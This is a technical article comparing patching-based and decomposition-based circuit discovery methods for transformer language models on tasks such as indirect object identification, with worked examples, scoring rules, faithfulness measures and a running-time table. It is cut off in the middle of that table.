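# Decomposition-based and patching-based circuit discovery compared: speed, agreement and faithfulness

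## What is a circuit, and what would it mean for two methods to agree on one?

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which internal computations of a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers choose one narrow behaviour of a language model, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for the small part of the model that carries it out, called a circuit. They found the first circuits in language models through long series of manual experiments. Since 2023 they have also written algorithms to automate the search.

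Circuit discovery algorithms come in two broad families. Patching-based methods replace an internal value of the model and measure or estimate how the output changes. Decomposition-based methods split the model's own internal values into parts and trace how much each component contributed. Comparing them means asking how long each takes, whether they pick out the same components, and whether those components still do the task on their own.

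### Heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one number for each possible next token, where a higher logit means a higher probability.

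Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. These comparisons produce weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors at those positions. A head "attends to" a token when it puts much of its weight there. MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one position at a time and transform what is already in the stream. GPT-2 Small, the model used in most of the experiments, has 12 layers, each with one MLP block and 12 heads, for a total of 144 heads. The notation 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

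Every block adds to the same stream, so the input to any block is a sum of the earlier blocks' outputs. We can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are components (heads, MLP blocks, or smaller units such as single neurons). An edge runs from one component to any later component that reads its output, even several layers away. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph that is responsible for some behaviour.

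Some methods select nodes and others select edges, which are far more numerous. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, but Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count 32,923 edges in it when they treat each head's query, key and value inputs separately. A circuit of nodes keeps all the connections among its heads, while a circuit of edges can keep a head and drop most of its connections, so a result for one kind of circuit may not hold for the other.

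### Patching and ablation on one sentence

GPT-2 Small continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so the task of choosing between them is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues score the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

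A counterfactual prompt is a matched sentence in which the right answer changes or disappears. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. Putting three unrelated names into the three slots keeps the grammar the same but leaves no right answer.

Activation patching combines the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

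1. Run the original sentence and store the output (the activation) of each component.
2. Run the counterfactual sentence and record the logit difference.
3. Run the counterfactual sentence again, but overwrite one component's activation, say that of head 9.9, with the value stored in the original run.

If the preference for "Mary" comes back, head 9.9 carries information that the answer depends on. Zhang and Nanda rescale the effect so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. With made-up numbers, if the logit difference is 3.5 on the original sentence, −3.5 on the counterfactual and 0 after patching, the head's effect is 3.5 / 7 = 0.5. Researchers can also patch a counterfactual value into the original run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring a value tests whether the component is sufficient for the behaviour, and corrupting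 one tests whether it is necessary. A finer version, path patching, changes what one component sends to a chosen later component and holds other routes fixed.

Ablation uses similar machinery to remove a component's information, usually for many components at once. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the task score survives. They have three common choices of what to put in place of the real activation:

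- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the activation's usual average value, and zero may be far from that average.
- Mean ablation substitutes an average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues average over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template. The average still encodes that a head is outputting some name, but no longer which name. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have removed too little, because every one of them repeats a name, and the fact of the repetition would have survived.
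- Counterfactual ablation substitutes the component's activation on the paired counterfactual prompt. Conmy and colleagues prefer it, on the argument that zeros and averages push the model into internal states that no real input would produce.

The choice can change the verdict on a circuit, which matters later for the faithfulness results.

### Three tasks with hand-found circuits

Most comparisons of methods use the same three tasks, because each already had a circuit that people had worked out by hand, called its reference circuit.

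The largest is the IOI circuit, which has 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues found it by starting from the logits of GPT-2 Small and tracing backwards with path patching, at each step looking for the heads that fed the ones they had just found. The table shows the role of each class in the example sentence. The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
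|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", write that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and write that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and write the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the sentence, read that signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
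| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the end, attend to the same name but lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 (much like name movers); 9.7, 10.2, 11.2, 11.9 (less so) | Contribute little until someone ablates the name movers, then take over much of the copying |

The last two classes cause most of the problems for automated methods. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, so a search for components that help will miss them. Wang and colleagues speculate that these components make confident mistakes less likely. Backup name movers are hard to detect in an intact model. The researchers discovered them when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

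The 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when every other head was mean-ablated and the MLP blocks were left intact. Ablating every MLP block except the first turned the logit difference negative (−1.1), so the 26 heads form a circuit only together with MLP blocks that nobody had analysed.

The Greater-than task also uses GPT-2 Small. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 32. Their score is the total probability on valid years minus the total on invalid ones. It ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 Small scores 0.817. For the counterfactual prompts, they changed the start year to end in 01, which makes nearly any completion valid. In their circuit, a handful of attention heads in layers 5 to 9 copy the start year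 to the end of the sentence. MLP blocks 9, 10 and 11 then raise the probability of years above it, and MLP block 8 mostly feeds those three. With the rest of the model on counterfactual input, the circuit scored 0.727, which the paper reports as 89.5% of the original score. Giving the counterfactual input to only the circuit instead produced a score of −0.366.

Methods that score only heads need a heads-only version of this circuit. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses eight heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) and leaves every MLP block running. These heads score 0.768.

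Docstring completion uses a much smaller model, with four layers, 32 heads and no MLP blocks. The prompt is a Python function with a list of arguments, such as `files, obj, state, size, shape, option`, followed by a docstring that describes `state` and then `size`, so the correct next argument is `shape`. The model has to find the last documented argument in the function definition and then copy the name that comes after it. The score is the logit of the correct argument minus the highest logit among the other argument names. The counterfactual prompts have random names in both the definition and the docstring.

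Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak found the docstring circuit by hand, and Hsu and colleagues list its eight heads as 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 do the final copying. Adding heads 0.1, 1.0 and 2.3 improves performance and gives an "augmented" circuit of 11 heads. The full model gets the answer right only 60 to 65% of the time, so Hsu and colleagues test on the prompts where it succeeds. On those prompts, the eight-head circuit is right 54% of the time and the 11-head circuit 66%.

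### What two methods could agree about

Two methods might agree by selecting the same components, giving components the same scores, or finding circuits that keep the same behaviour when researchers ablate everything else. Each kind of agreement needs its own measure.

For selection, the simplest measure is recall, the share of the reference components that a method finds. If a method picks 20 heads for IOI and 13 of them are among the 26 reference heads, its recall is 13/26 = 0.5. Recall does not penalise extra picks, so a method that selected all 144 heads would score 1. Jaccard overlap does penalise them, because it divides the number of components in both sets by the number in either set, which gives 13/33 = 0.39 in the same example. It also suits comparisons between two automated methods, where neither set is the reference.

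Both measures depend on the cut-off a method uses to decide which components belong to the circuit. ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all cut-offs. Researchers relax the cut-off step by step, plot the share of reference components admitted against the share of other components admitted, and take the area under the curve. For a method that ranks components, this area equals the probability that a random reference component ranks above a random other one, so a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. Suppose a model has five heads, and the two reference heads rank first and third. Of the six pairs of a reference head and another head, the reference head ranks higher in five, so the AUC is 5/6 = 0.83.

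AUC can be high even when the selection is rather poor, if the reference circuit is a small part of the model. For example, if 12 of the 118 non-reference heads in GPT-2 Small outranked all 26 IOI heads, the AUC would be 106/118 = 0.90, but only 14 of the top 26 heads would be IOI heads.

Agreement on scores is a stricter demand. Two methods can both rank head 9.9 first while one attributes half of the total effect to it and the other a tenth. Researchers test for this agreement by correlating one method's scores with another's, or with the measured effect of patching each component. If the scores are in different units, researchers can compare only their order.

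For behaviour the standard measure is faithfulness:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the task score, C the circuit with everything outside it ablated, M the full model, and ∅ the model with every candidate component ablated. On the docstring task, Hsu and colleagues report 3.661 for the full model, −2.095 with all heads ablated and 2.884 for the eight-head reference circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is therefore 4.979/5.756 = 0.87. (Their Greater-than table also lists −2.095, which looks like a copying error because that score cannot go below −1.) Without subtracting the baseline, the result would be 2.884/3.661 = 0.79, so percentages from papers that skip this step, including the 87% for IOI, are not on the same scale. The ratio can also exceed 1, such as when a circuit leaves out negative heads. Some benchmarks use circuit-model distance (CMD), which is the ratio's distance from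 1 averaged over many circuit sizes.

The number of heads two circuits share can be a poor guide to whether they behave alike, and the IOI paper has an example in each direction. Wang and colleagues built a smaller baseline circuit without the negative heads, the backup heads and a few others. By their description it has 13 heads, so its recall and its Jaccard overlap with the full 26-head circuit are both 0.5. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit, which missed by 0.46. They also tested the full circuit without its four S-inhibition heads. The remaining 22 heads have a recall and an overlap of 0.85, but their logit difference was 0.24, against 3.56 for the full model. Overlap can mislead because it counts every head equally, even though the computation depends on a few that nothing else in the circuit can replace.

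### Why a hand-found circuit is an imperfect standard

Some decisions about which heads belong in the circuit were judgement calls. Wang and colleagues write that they "arbitrarily" kept the eight backup heads that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other class. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. An automated method that misses the other four has lower recall because its results don't match that cut-off.

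The IOI circuit also failed the hardest test in the paper that introduced it. If a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two with similar scores. The scores were similar when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class, but a search for bad cases found sets where they differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit's 26 heads leave out, and a method that finds some of them will be marked wrong when compared against this circuit.

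Reference circuits made of edges involve even more guesswork. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues connected every member of a class to every member of each class it feeds. This gave 1,041 edges, most of which nobody had tested individually. They warn that hand-found circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

Papers also sometimes use different references for the same circuit. Conmy and colleagues leave heads 0.2 and 0.4 out of the docstring circuit, while Hsu and colleagues include them. Hanna and colleagues name seven Greater-than heads in their main text, and the later list of eight adds 6.1. The IOI list in Hsu and colleagues has 11.0 where the original has 11.10, which is probably a misprint. A difference of two heads out of eight can change an AUC noticeably, though one out of 26 hardly affects it.

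Using the three reference circuits as the standard favors patching-based methods to some extent, because all three came out of patching experiments. The advantage is limited, since the human analysts did much more than patch heads one at a time. When Zhang and Nanda did only that on IOI, swapping the second name and measuring logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers and neither of the two main duplicate-token heads.

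A reference circuit also describes one trained model, not the task in general. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) reports that a one-layer model with two heads, trained only on a symbolic version of IOI, learned it perfectly. Even a single model may have more than one correct circuit for a task. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with different edges that performed the same computation, so low overlap between the circuits two methods find does not by itself mean that either method is wrong.

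## How does each method decide that a component matters?

Each method either scores every component or edge or decides directly whether to keep it, then builds the circuit from the results. The scoring rules differ most where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same component. This is common in transformers, because one earlier component can feed an attention head's queries, keys and values, which the head multiplies together.

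The methods can give the same component different scores, even in an example as small as y = x × x, where a source x feeds both factors. Suppose x is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the reference, which is whatever the method compares the prompt with, such as a counterfactual prompt or an average over many prompts. Then y is 9 on the original and 1 on the reference, and the methods' scores for x range from 4 to 12. Papers differ on which value they subtract from which, so a positive score here always means that x raised y.

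### Deleting edges one at a time

ACDC measures effects by running the model. It needs a graph of the model, a set of prompts with matching counterfactual prompts, and a tolerance τ. Conmy and colleagues start from the complete graph and work backwards from the output:

1. Take the next component, beginning with the output itself.
2. Choose one edge into it and overwrite what that edge carries with its value on the counterfactual prompt.
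3. Run the model and compare its predictions with the full model's. The default measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
4. If this deletion raised the divergence by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. After testing every edge into the component, move on to the next component towards the input.

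A larger τ gives a smaller circuit. The search returns the surviving edges unranked, so researchers have to repeat it with many values of τ to plot a ROC curve.

Each test uses a model that already lacks the edges deleted in earlier tests, so the order of testing can affect whether an edge is kept. Conmy and colleagues test later layers before earlier ones. They found that the order changed the results on one task, in which the model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt.

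The product shows why. It has two edges from x, one to each factor. Overwriting the first edge lowers y by 6, from 9 to 3. Once that edge is deleted, overwriting the second lowers y by only 2, from 3 to 1, although it would have lowered y by 6 if the first edge were still in place. If we use the drop in y as the measure and set the tolerance at 7, ACDC deletes both edges, even though together they lower y by 8. Exact patching also gives x a score of 8, because it replaces x itself and so changes both factors at once.

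ACDC can also use the task score in place of KL divergence, but then it deletes every edge whose removal improves the score. As a result, when Conmy and colleagues optimised for logit difference, their IOI runs did not recover the negative name movers, which are heads that lower the logit of the right answer. KL divergence penalises a change in either direction, but ACDC still recovered these heads only at very small values of τ.

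### Estimating the change with gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids running the model once per edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate every edge's effect from the gradient, which is the rate at which the task score changes when an activation changes slightly:

EAP score = (activation on the counterfactual − activation on the original) · (gradient of the task score at the original)

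Activations are vectors, so the dot stands for a dot product. Syed and colleagues average this score over many prompt pairs, take the absolute value and keep the k edges with the largest results. An edge from a negative head can therefore rank as high as one from a helpful head.

The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has. One backward pass is enough because a component's input is the sum of the edges into it, so a small change to any one edge has the same effect as changing the sum by that amount. The edges into a component therefore share one gradient and differ only in how much their activations change between the two prompts.

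EAP approximates the task score as linear between the two prompts. In the product, the slope of x² at x = 3 is 6 and x changes by 2, so EAP gives 2 × 6 = 12, where exact patching gives 8. If we score the two edges separately, each gets 2 × 3 = 6, which is exactly the drop from overwriting that edge alone. Adding these scores gives 12, which is too high because it counts part of the change twice.

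In a real model, the estimate for a single edge can also be wrong because later layers are not linear. Syed and colleagues examined one badly estimated edge in the docstring task by gradually moving its activation from the original value to the counterfactual one. The logit difference rose and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the total change. They found the same pattern in other outliers, all edges from the model's embeddings (the vectors that encode the tokens and their positions). They suggest this happens because a blend of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

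EAP fails more seriously when the gradient is zero, so it cannot use ACDC's default measure, KL divergence. The KL divergence between a model and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient in the intact model is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead use task scores such as logit difference.

EAP-IG changes only the gradient term, replacing the single gradient with an average. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) follow integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring inputs. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in several steps (five in their experiments), run the model on each blend, and average the gradients. Most blends are away from the point where the KL gradient vanishes, so the average is generally not zero.

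They also select edges differently, starting from the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that feeds into a component already in the circuit. Taking the top k edges instead can include some that have no path to the output.

In the product, the slope rises steadily from 2 at the reference to 6 at the original. The average slope is 4, so with many steps the score approaches 2 × 4 = 8, the same as exact patching. Five evenly spaced steps give 8.8 if they include the original prompt but not the reference, and 7.2 if they include the reference but not the original. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a commonly used implementation, EAP-IG with a single step takes its gradient at the counterfactual prompt, so it does not reduce to EAP.

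The match with exact patching is also a feature of this example, in which nothing changes except x. When researchers blend the inputs of a real model, every activation moves at once. A variant by Samuel Marks and colleagues blends only the activation they are scoring and leaves the rest of the prompt as it was. Both versions give 8 for x, but they disagree about its two edges:

- Blending the inputs moves both factors. While we score one edge, the other factor averages 2, so each edge gets 2 × 2 = 4, and the two scores add up to the full change of 8.
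- Blending only one edge leaves the other factor at 3, so each edge gets 6. This is the correct effect of overwriting that edge alone, but the two scores add up to 12.

Arora and colleagues point out another shortcut in EAP-IG. It multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change, which is accurate only if the activation changes by about the same amount from one blend to the next.

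### Splitting activations into two parts

CD-T scores an attention head, the source, by splitting its output into two parts and carrying both forward through the model, without replacing any activations. Hsu and colleagues adapted it from contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs. The source's output is the sum β + γ, where the irrelevant part γ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts and the relevant part β is this prompt's deviation from that average. After every operation the two parts still add up to the real activation, but a term counts as relevant only if it depends on β alone.

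An attention head has four kinds of operation, and each has its own rule:

1. Linear maps produce the queries, keys and values. The weights apply to each part separately, and the two parts share the bias (a constant that the map adds) in proportion to their sizes. If β is 2, γ is 1, the weight is 1 and the bias is 3, the new parts are 2 + 2 = 4 and 1 + 1 = 2.
2. For attention scores, the relevant part is the relevant query times the relevant key, with the usual scaling. The irrelevant part is the full score minus that.
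3. The softmax turns scores into weights that sum to one. The relevant weights are the softmax of the relevant scores alone, and the irrelevant weights are the real weights minus these.
4. For the head's output, the relevant part is the relevant weights times the relevant values, and everything else is irrelevant. A final linear map then follows the first rule.

For other operations, CD-T relies on rules from the earlier work on contextual decomposition.

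In the product, β is 3 − 1 = 2 and γ is 1. The relevant part of y is 2 × 2 = 4, and the other 5 is irrelevant. The parts always add up to the real activation, and in that sense Hsu and colleagues are right to describe their equations as free of approximations. But the equations also depend on a choice to count every product of β and γ as irrelevant.

If a source changes the values at some token but contributes nothing to the attention scores, its relevant scores are all zero, and the softmax rule turns them into equal weights. A head that can see ten tokens might put a weight of 0.9 on the token that the source changed, but by the published equations the relevant part passes through with a weight of only 0.1.

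The rules also discount heads that work by changing where other heads attend. In IOI, the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, while the keys and values at "Mary" and "John" come from other components. The products of the changed queries with those keys and values are mixed terms, so the rules count them as irrelevant. An S-inhibition head can still get a score, because it also changes the key and value at the end position, which a name mover can attend to. But this score doesn't measure the effect on the name movers' attention that Wang and colleagues named the heads for.

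To build a circuit, Hsu and colleagues apply the decomposition in a loop that runs from the output back to earlier heads:

1. Make the model's output the target. Split the output of each earlier head in turn, carry the parts forward to the target and compute a relevance score.
2. Add the highest-scoring heads to the circuit. In the experiments that compare CD-T with hand-found circuits, these are somewhere between the top 1% and the top 10%.
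3. Prune the circuit by leaving out each head in turn. If the circuit does better on the task without a head, drop it, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. Stop if the circuit performs about as well as the full model, or no better than it did in the previous round. Otherwise make the new heads the targets and search the heads before them.

When the target is another head, the relevance score is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the target's relevant part, divided by the same sum for its irrelevant part. In the product this is 4/5 = 0.8. With several targets, the score is the sum of their ratios. When the target is the output, Hsu and colleagues recommend computing the task score from the relevant part, although their written algorithm uses the ratio throughout.

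They also divide each score by the average for its layer, because scores tend to differ in scale from layer to layer. At entries where the two parts have opposite signs, they set one part to zero and the other to their sum, which keeps the parts from growing without limit while cancelling each other out.

The ratio ignores sign, so a head that pushes the target in the wrong direction scores as high as one that pushes equally hard in the right direction. Hsu and colleagues consider this an advantage because it lets CD-T find negative name movers. However, the pruning step in their written algorithm removes any head whose absence improves the task score, which includes negative name movers. In the text, they describe a milder pruning step that removes the heads with the smallest effects, and they sometimes skipped it. Whether negative heads survive into the final circuit may therefore depend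 on which version someone runs.

CD-T selects heads rather than edges. It combines every route from a source to the target into one score, including the direct connection and indirect routes through other heads and MLP blocks.

### Tracing back from the prediction

Information flow routes (IFR) use the fact that each vector in the residual stream is a sum. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, draw a graph in which the nodes are the stream's vectors at each token, before and after each block. The edges are the vectors that add up to each node: the unchanged stream from below, the outputs of the attention heads, and the output of the MLP block. An edge z is important to a node y if it lies close to it:

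proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. An edge's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all edges into the same node.

For example, take y = (3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1), which has size 4. The first vector's distance from y is 1, so its proximity is 4 − 1 = 3. The second vector's distance is 3, so its proximity is 4 − 3 = 1. Their importances are 0.75 and 0.25.

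IFR gives zero importance to a vector that opposes the sum. For example, if y = (4, 0) + (−1, 0) = (3, 0), the second vector is at a distance of 4 from a sum of size 3, so its proximity would be 3 − 4 = −1, which the formula sets to zero. The first vector gets an importance of 1. CD-T's ratio, by contrast, would count the size of the second vector whatever its direction.

The search starts at the last token's final vector. It keeps the edges whose importance is above a threshold (0.03 or 0.04 in the GPT-2 Small experiments), moves to the vectors those edges come from, and repeats. Importance is measured separately at each vector and is not multiplied along a route. Two consecutive edges with an importance of 0.05 each would both pass a threshold of 0.04, even though multiplying their importances would give the edge farther from the final vector only 0.0025 of that vector.

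To score a head, Ferrando and Voita split its output into one vector for each token it attends to. Each vector is the attention weight on that token times a linear function of the token's representation. They treat the attention weights as constants, along with the divisor in layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before each block.

With these constants, IFR has no equivalent of the score for y = x × x. When an attention weight multiplies a value, IFR assigns all the credit to the value. It therefore gives the S-inhibition heads no credit for changing where the name movers attend. The S-inhibition heads can enter a route only through the vectors they add to the residual stream at the end of the sentence.

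The proximity formula doesn't refer to the task either. A patching score for IOI depends on the choice between "Mary" and "John", so a head that raised both logits equally would score about zero. IFR scores a head's share of the whole vector, including whatever that vector encodes about grammar or names in general. Ferrando and Voita found several heads that were in nearly every IOI route but not in the circuit found by hand. To isolate the task, they also traced routes for prompts with three unrelated names and subtracted how often each head appeared in those routes from how often it appeared in the IOI routes, which removed the generic heads.

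### Relevance coefficients in the patching formula

Relevance patching (RelP) combines the two families. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula of attribution patching and replace its gradient:

RelP score = (activation on the counterfactual − activation on the original) · (relevance coefficient)

The activation difference and the task score come from patching. The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts with the model's output and passes it backwards layer by layer, dividing each component's share among its inputs. Its rules aim to keep the total the same at every layer. In practice, researchers run the model as usual and change only the backward pass, treating parts of the nonlinear operations as constants ("freezing" them). There are four main rules for transformers:

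- Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size, and the rule freezes the divisor. Without the rule, the stream can lose its credit. Doubling the whole vector leaves the normalised result unchanged, so the vector times its gradient is zero, even though all the information passes through it.
- In attention, the rule freezes the weights, so that credit flows only through the values, as in IFR.
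- The common activation functions in MLP blocks multiply a number by a gate that depends on the same number. The rule freezes the gate.
- Many newer models have gated MLP blocks, which multiply together two vectors computed from the same input. The half rule divides the gradient through this product by two.

Arora and colleagues prove that the half rule is necessary. With everything else frozen, doubling the input of a gated MLP block quadruples its output, as with x². For any function that scales this way, the input times the gradient equals twice the output. For x² at x = 3, this product is 3 × 6 = 18, while the output is 9. Without the half rule, credit would therefore double each time it passed back through a gated MLP block.

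With the reference at 1, the half rule turns the gradient of 6 into a coefficient of 3, so RelP gives x a score of 2 × 3 = 6. Freezing one factor at 3 also gives 6, but assigns all of it to the unfrozen edge, whereas the half rule assigns 3 to each edge. Both scores fall short of the actual change of 8. The proof guarantees that scores add up to the output when the reference is zero, not that they add up to the change between two prompts.

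"RelP" also refers to two somewhat different procedures. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the frozen-attention rule but did not use it in their experiments. They applied the half rule only to the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, because their GPT-2 and Pythia models have no gated MLP blocks. Their method in GPT-2 therefore differs from ordinary attribution patching only in how it treats normalisation and activation functions. If the two factors in the example were an attention weight and a value, this version would use the ordinary gradient and give 12.

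Arora and colleagues, who developed the method at the same time and adopted the name, do freeze the attention weights. Their version therefore gives an S-inhibition head no credit for changing a name mover's queries, whereas the other version does.

Arora and colleagues also score edges between neurons. They can either let credit pass through the MLP blocks in between, which gives the total effect of one neuron on another, or stop it there, which leaves out the indirect routes through those blocks. CD-T always includes the indirect routes.

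### Where each rule puts the interaction

Writing x as β + γ, with β = 2 and γ = 1, separates the scores in the example:

x² = β² + 2βγ + γ² = 4 + 4 + 1

The first term depends only on the deviation from the reference, the middle term (the interaction) depends on both the deviation and the reference, and the last depends only on the reference. The table expands each score for x into these terms, next to the scores for x's two edges.

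| Rule | Score for x | In terms of β and γ | Scores for the two edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 8 | β² + 2βγ | 6 and 6, when patched separately |
| EAP | 12 | 2β² + 2βγ | 6 and 6 |
| EAP-IG with many steps | 8 | β² + 2βγ | 4 and 4 |
| RelP with one factor frozen | 6 | β² + βγ | 6 and 0 |
| RelP with the half rule | 6 | β² + βγ | 3 and 3 |
| CD-T | 4 | β² | Does not score edges |

Exact patching attributes the whole interaction to x, because the interaction disappears when x returns to its reference value. CD-T attributes none of it to x, because the interaction would also disappear if γ were zero. RelP attributes half of it to x. EAP also attributes the whole interaction to x, but counts β² twice.

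How much the rules disagree depends on the reference value. If it were 0, there would be no interaction, and every rule would give 9 except EAP, which would give 18. If x were 11 on the original prompt and 10 on the reference, exact patching would give 21, EAP 22, RelP 11 and CD-T 1. So EAP is most accurate when the two prompts produce similar activations, but CD-T then leaves out most of what patching measures.

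These gaps can change the ranking of heads, because CD-T reduces some heads' scores more than others, depending on how each head's output is used. An output that reaches the logits mostly by addition keeps nearly all of its relevant part, while one that acts by changing another head's attention can lose most of it. If CD-T reduced every head's score by the same factor, it would still select the same heads.

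### Which methods need a counterfactual prompt

| Method | What it scores | What it compares the prompt with |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Edges | Paired counterfactual prompts, or zeros |
| EAP and EAP-IG | Edges | Paired counterfactual prompts |
| CD-T | Attention heads, optionally at one token position | An average over a reference set |
| IFR | Edges between token vectors | Nothing, though a contrasting set is optional |
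| RelP | Any component | Paired counterfactual prompts, or zero |

CD-T does not need a matched partner for each prompt, but in the experiments by Hsu and colleagues, its averages come from the same kind of specially built data that patching uses. They nevertheless advertise the method as needing no hand-crafted examples. The data for IOI and docstring completion are the usual prompts with unrelated or random names, and the data for Greater-than are 100 prompts with no possible correct completion. For each new task, someone has to design such a set or use an average over general text, which would change what counts as a deviation.

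In the zero version of RelP, Arora and colleagues multiply each activation by its coefficient, without using a second prompt. In their main experiments, the task score still compares two answers, such as "is" and "are". In a case study on state capitals, they instead traced the sum of the five highest logits. This gives a result closer to IFR's because it covers everything that supports the prediction.

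Ferrando and Voita argue that dependence on counterfactual prompts makes patching fragile, using the Greater-than task as an example. Using IFR, they found that the same heads mattered on the original prompts and on the counterfactual ones, where the start year ends in 01. This makes sense because a war that began in 1701 cannot have ended in 1700, so the model still has a comparison to make. When they changed the start year to end in 00, which rules out no end year, the Greater-than heads became less important. Subtracting the 01 prompts as a baseline will therefore remove some of the computation that patching is meant to identify.

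The choice of replacement activations also matters for ACDC. Conmy and colleagues report that, on two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC did poorly with counterfactual activations and recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. I would not conclude from this that methods without a counterfactual are safer. Without one, a method cannot distinguish the heads that choose between "Mary" and "John" from those that would do the same work in any sentence.

 

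Ferrando and Voita also object that patching disturbs the model. When an intervention disables one component, later ones may compensate, as the backup name movers do in IOI. IFR, EAP, CD-T and RelP avoid this problem by scoring the intact model. ACDC does not avoid it, because it tests most edges after deleting others, but this can help it find backup heads that a score from the intact model may miss.

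The methods measure somewhat different things. ACDC tests whether an edge is necessary, given the edges already deleted. EAP and EAP-IG estimate how much the task score would change if an edge carried its counterfactual value. CD-T measures how much of a later activation depends only on a head's deviation from its average, and IFR measures what share of a vector comes from each term added to form it. RelP divides the task score among components by fixed rules.

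The methods will probably disagree somewhat even if every calculation is correct. They should disagree least about the name movers, whose output goes almost straight to the logits. They should disagree more about the S-inhibition heads, which act through other heads' attention, and about the negative and backup heads, whose measured importance depends on how a method treats sign and whether it intervenes.

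## How much time do the decomposition methods save?

In the published comparisons, the decomposition methods are about 100 times faster than ACDC, which is slow because it tests thousands of edges one at a time. They are not clearly faster than EAP, which also avoids testing edges one at a time and gets a similar speedup by using gradients.

### Published running times

Hsu and colleagues make the largest claim, that CD-T cuts circuit discovery "from hours to seconds". They ran CD-T, EAP and ACDC on IOI, Greater-than and docstring completion with an NVIDIA A100 GPU, and averaged each method's time over runs with different cut-offs. EAP took about as long as CD-T, so the claimed speedup is only over ACDC.

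Ferrando and Voita timed IFR on 50 IOI examples and compared the result with a published time for ACDC instead of rerunning ACDC. A gradient method achieved a similar speedup over the same ACDC time. *arena hackathon attribution patching* describes the prototype of EAP, which scored heads instead of edges. The prototype ran on an A10, a slower GPU than the A100 that the write-up lists for ACDC.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) timed all the main methods except IFR and RelP in one software library, CircuitKIT. The tests used GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, with 256 examples to find each circuit and 256 to evaluate it. The results table gives the combined time for discovery and evaluation, although the appendix describes it as discovery time.

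| Comparison | What the fast method scores | Hardware | Fast method | ACDC | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Heads | A100 | CD-T and EAP: seconds | Often hours | No exact figure |
| Ferrando and Voita | Edges between token vectors | One GPU, model not named | IFR: 5 s | 8 min, quoted | 96 |
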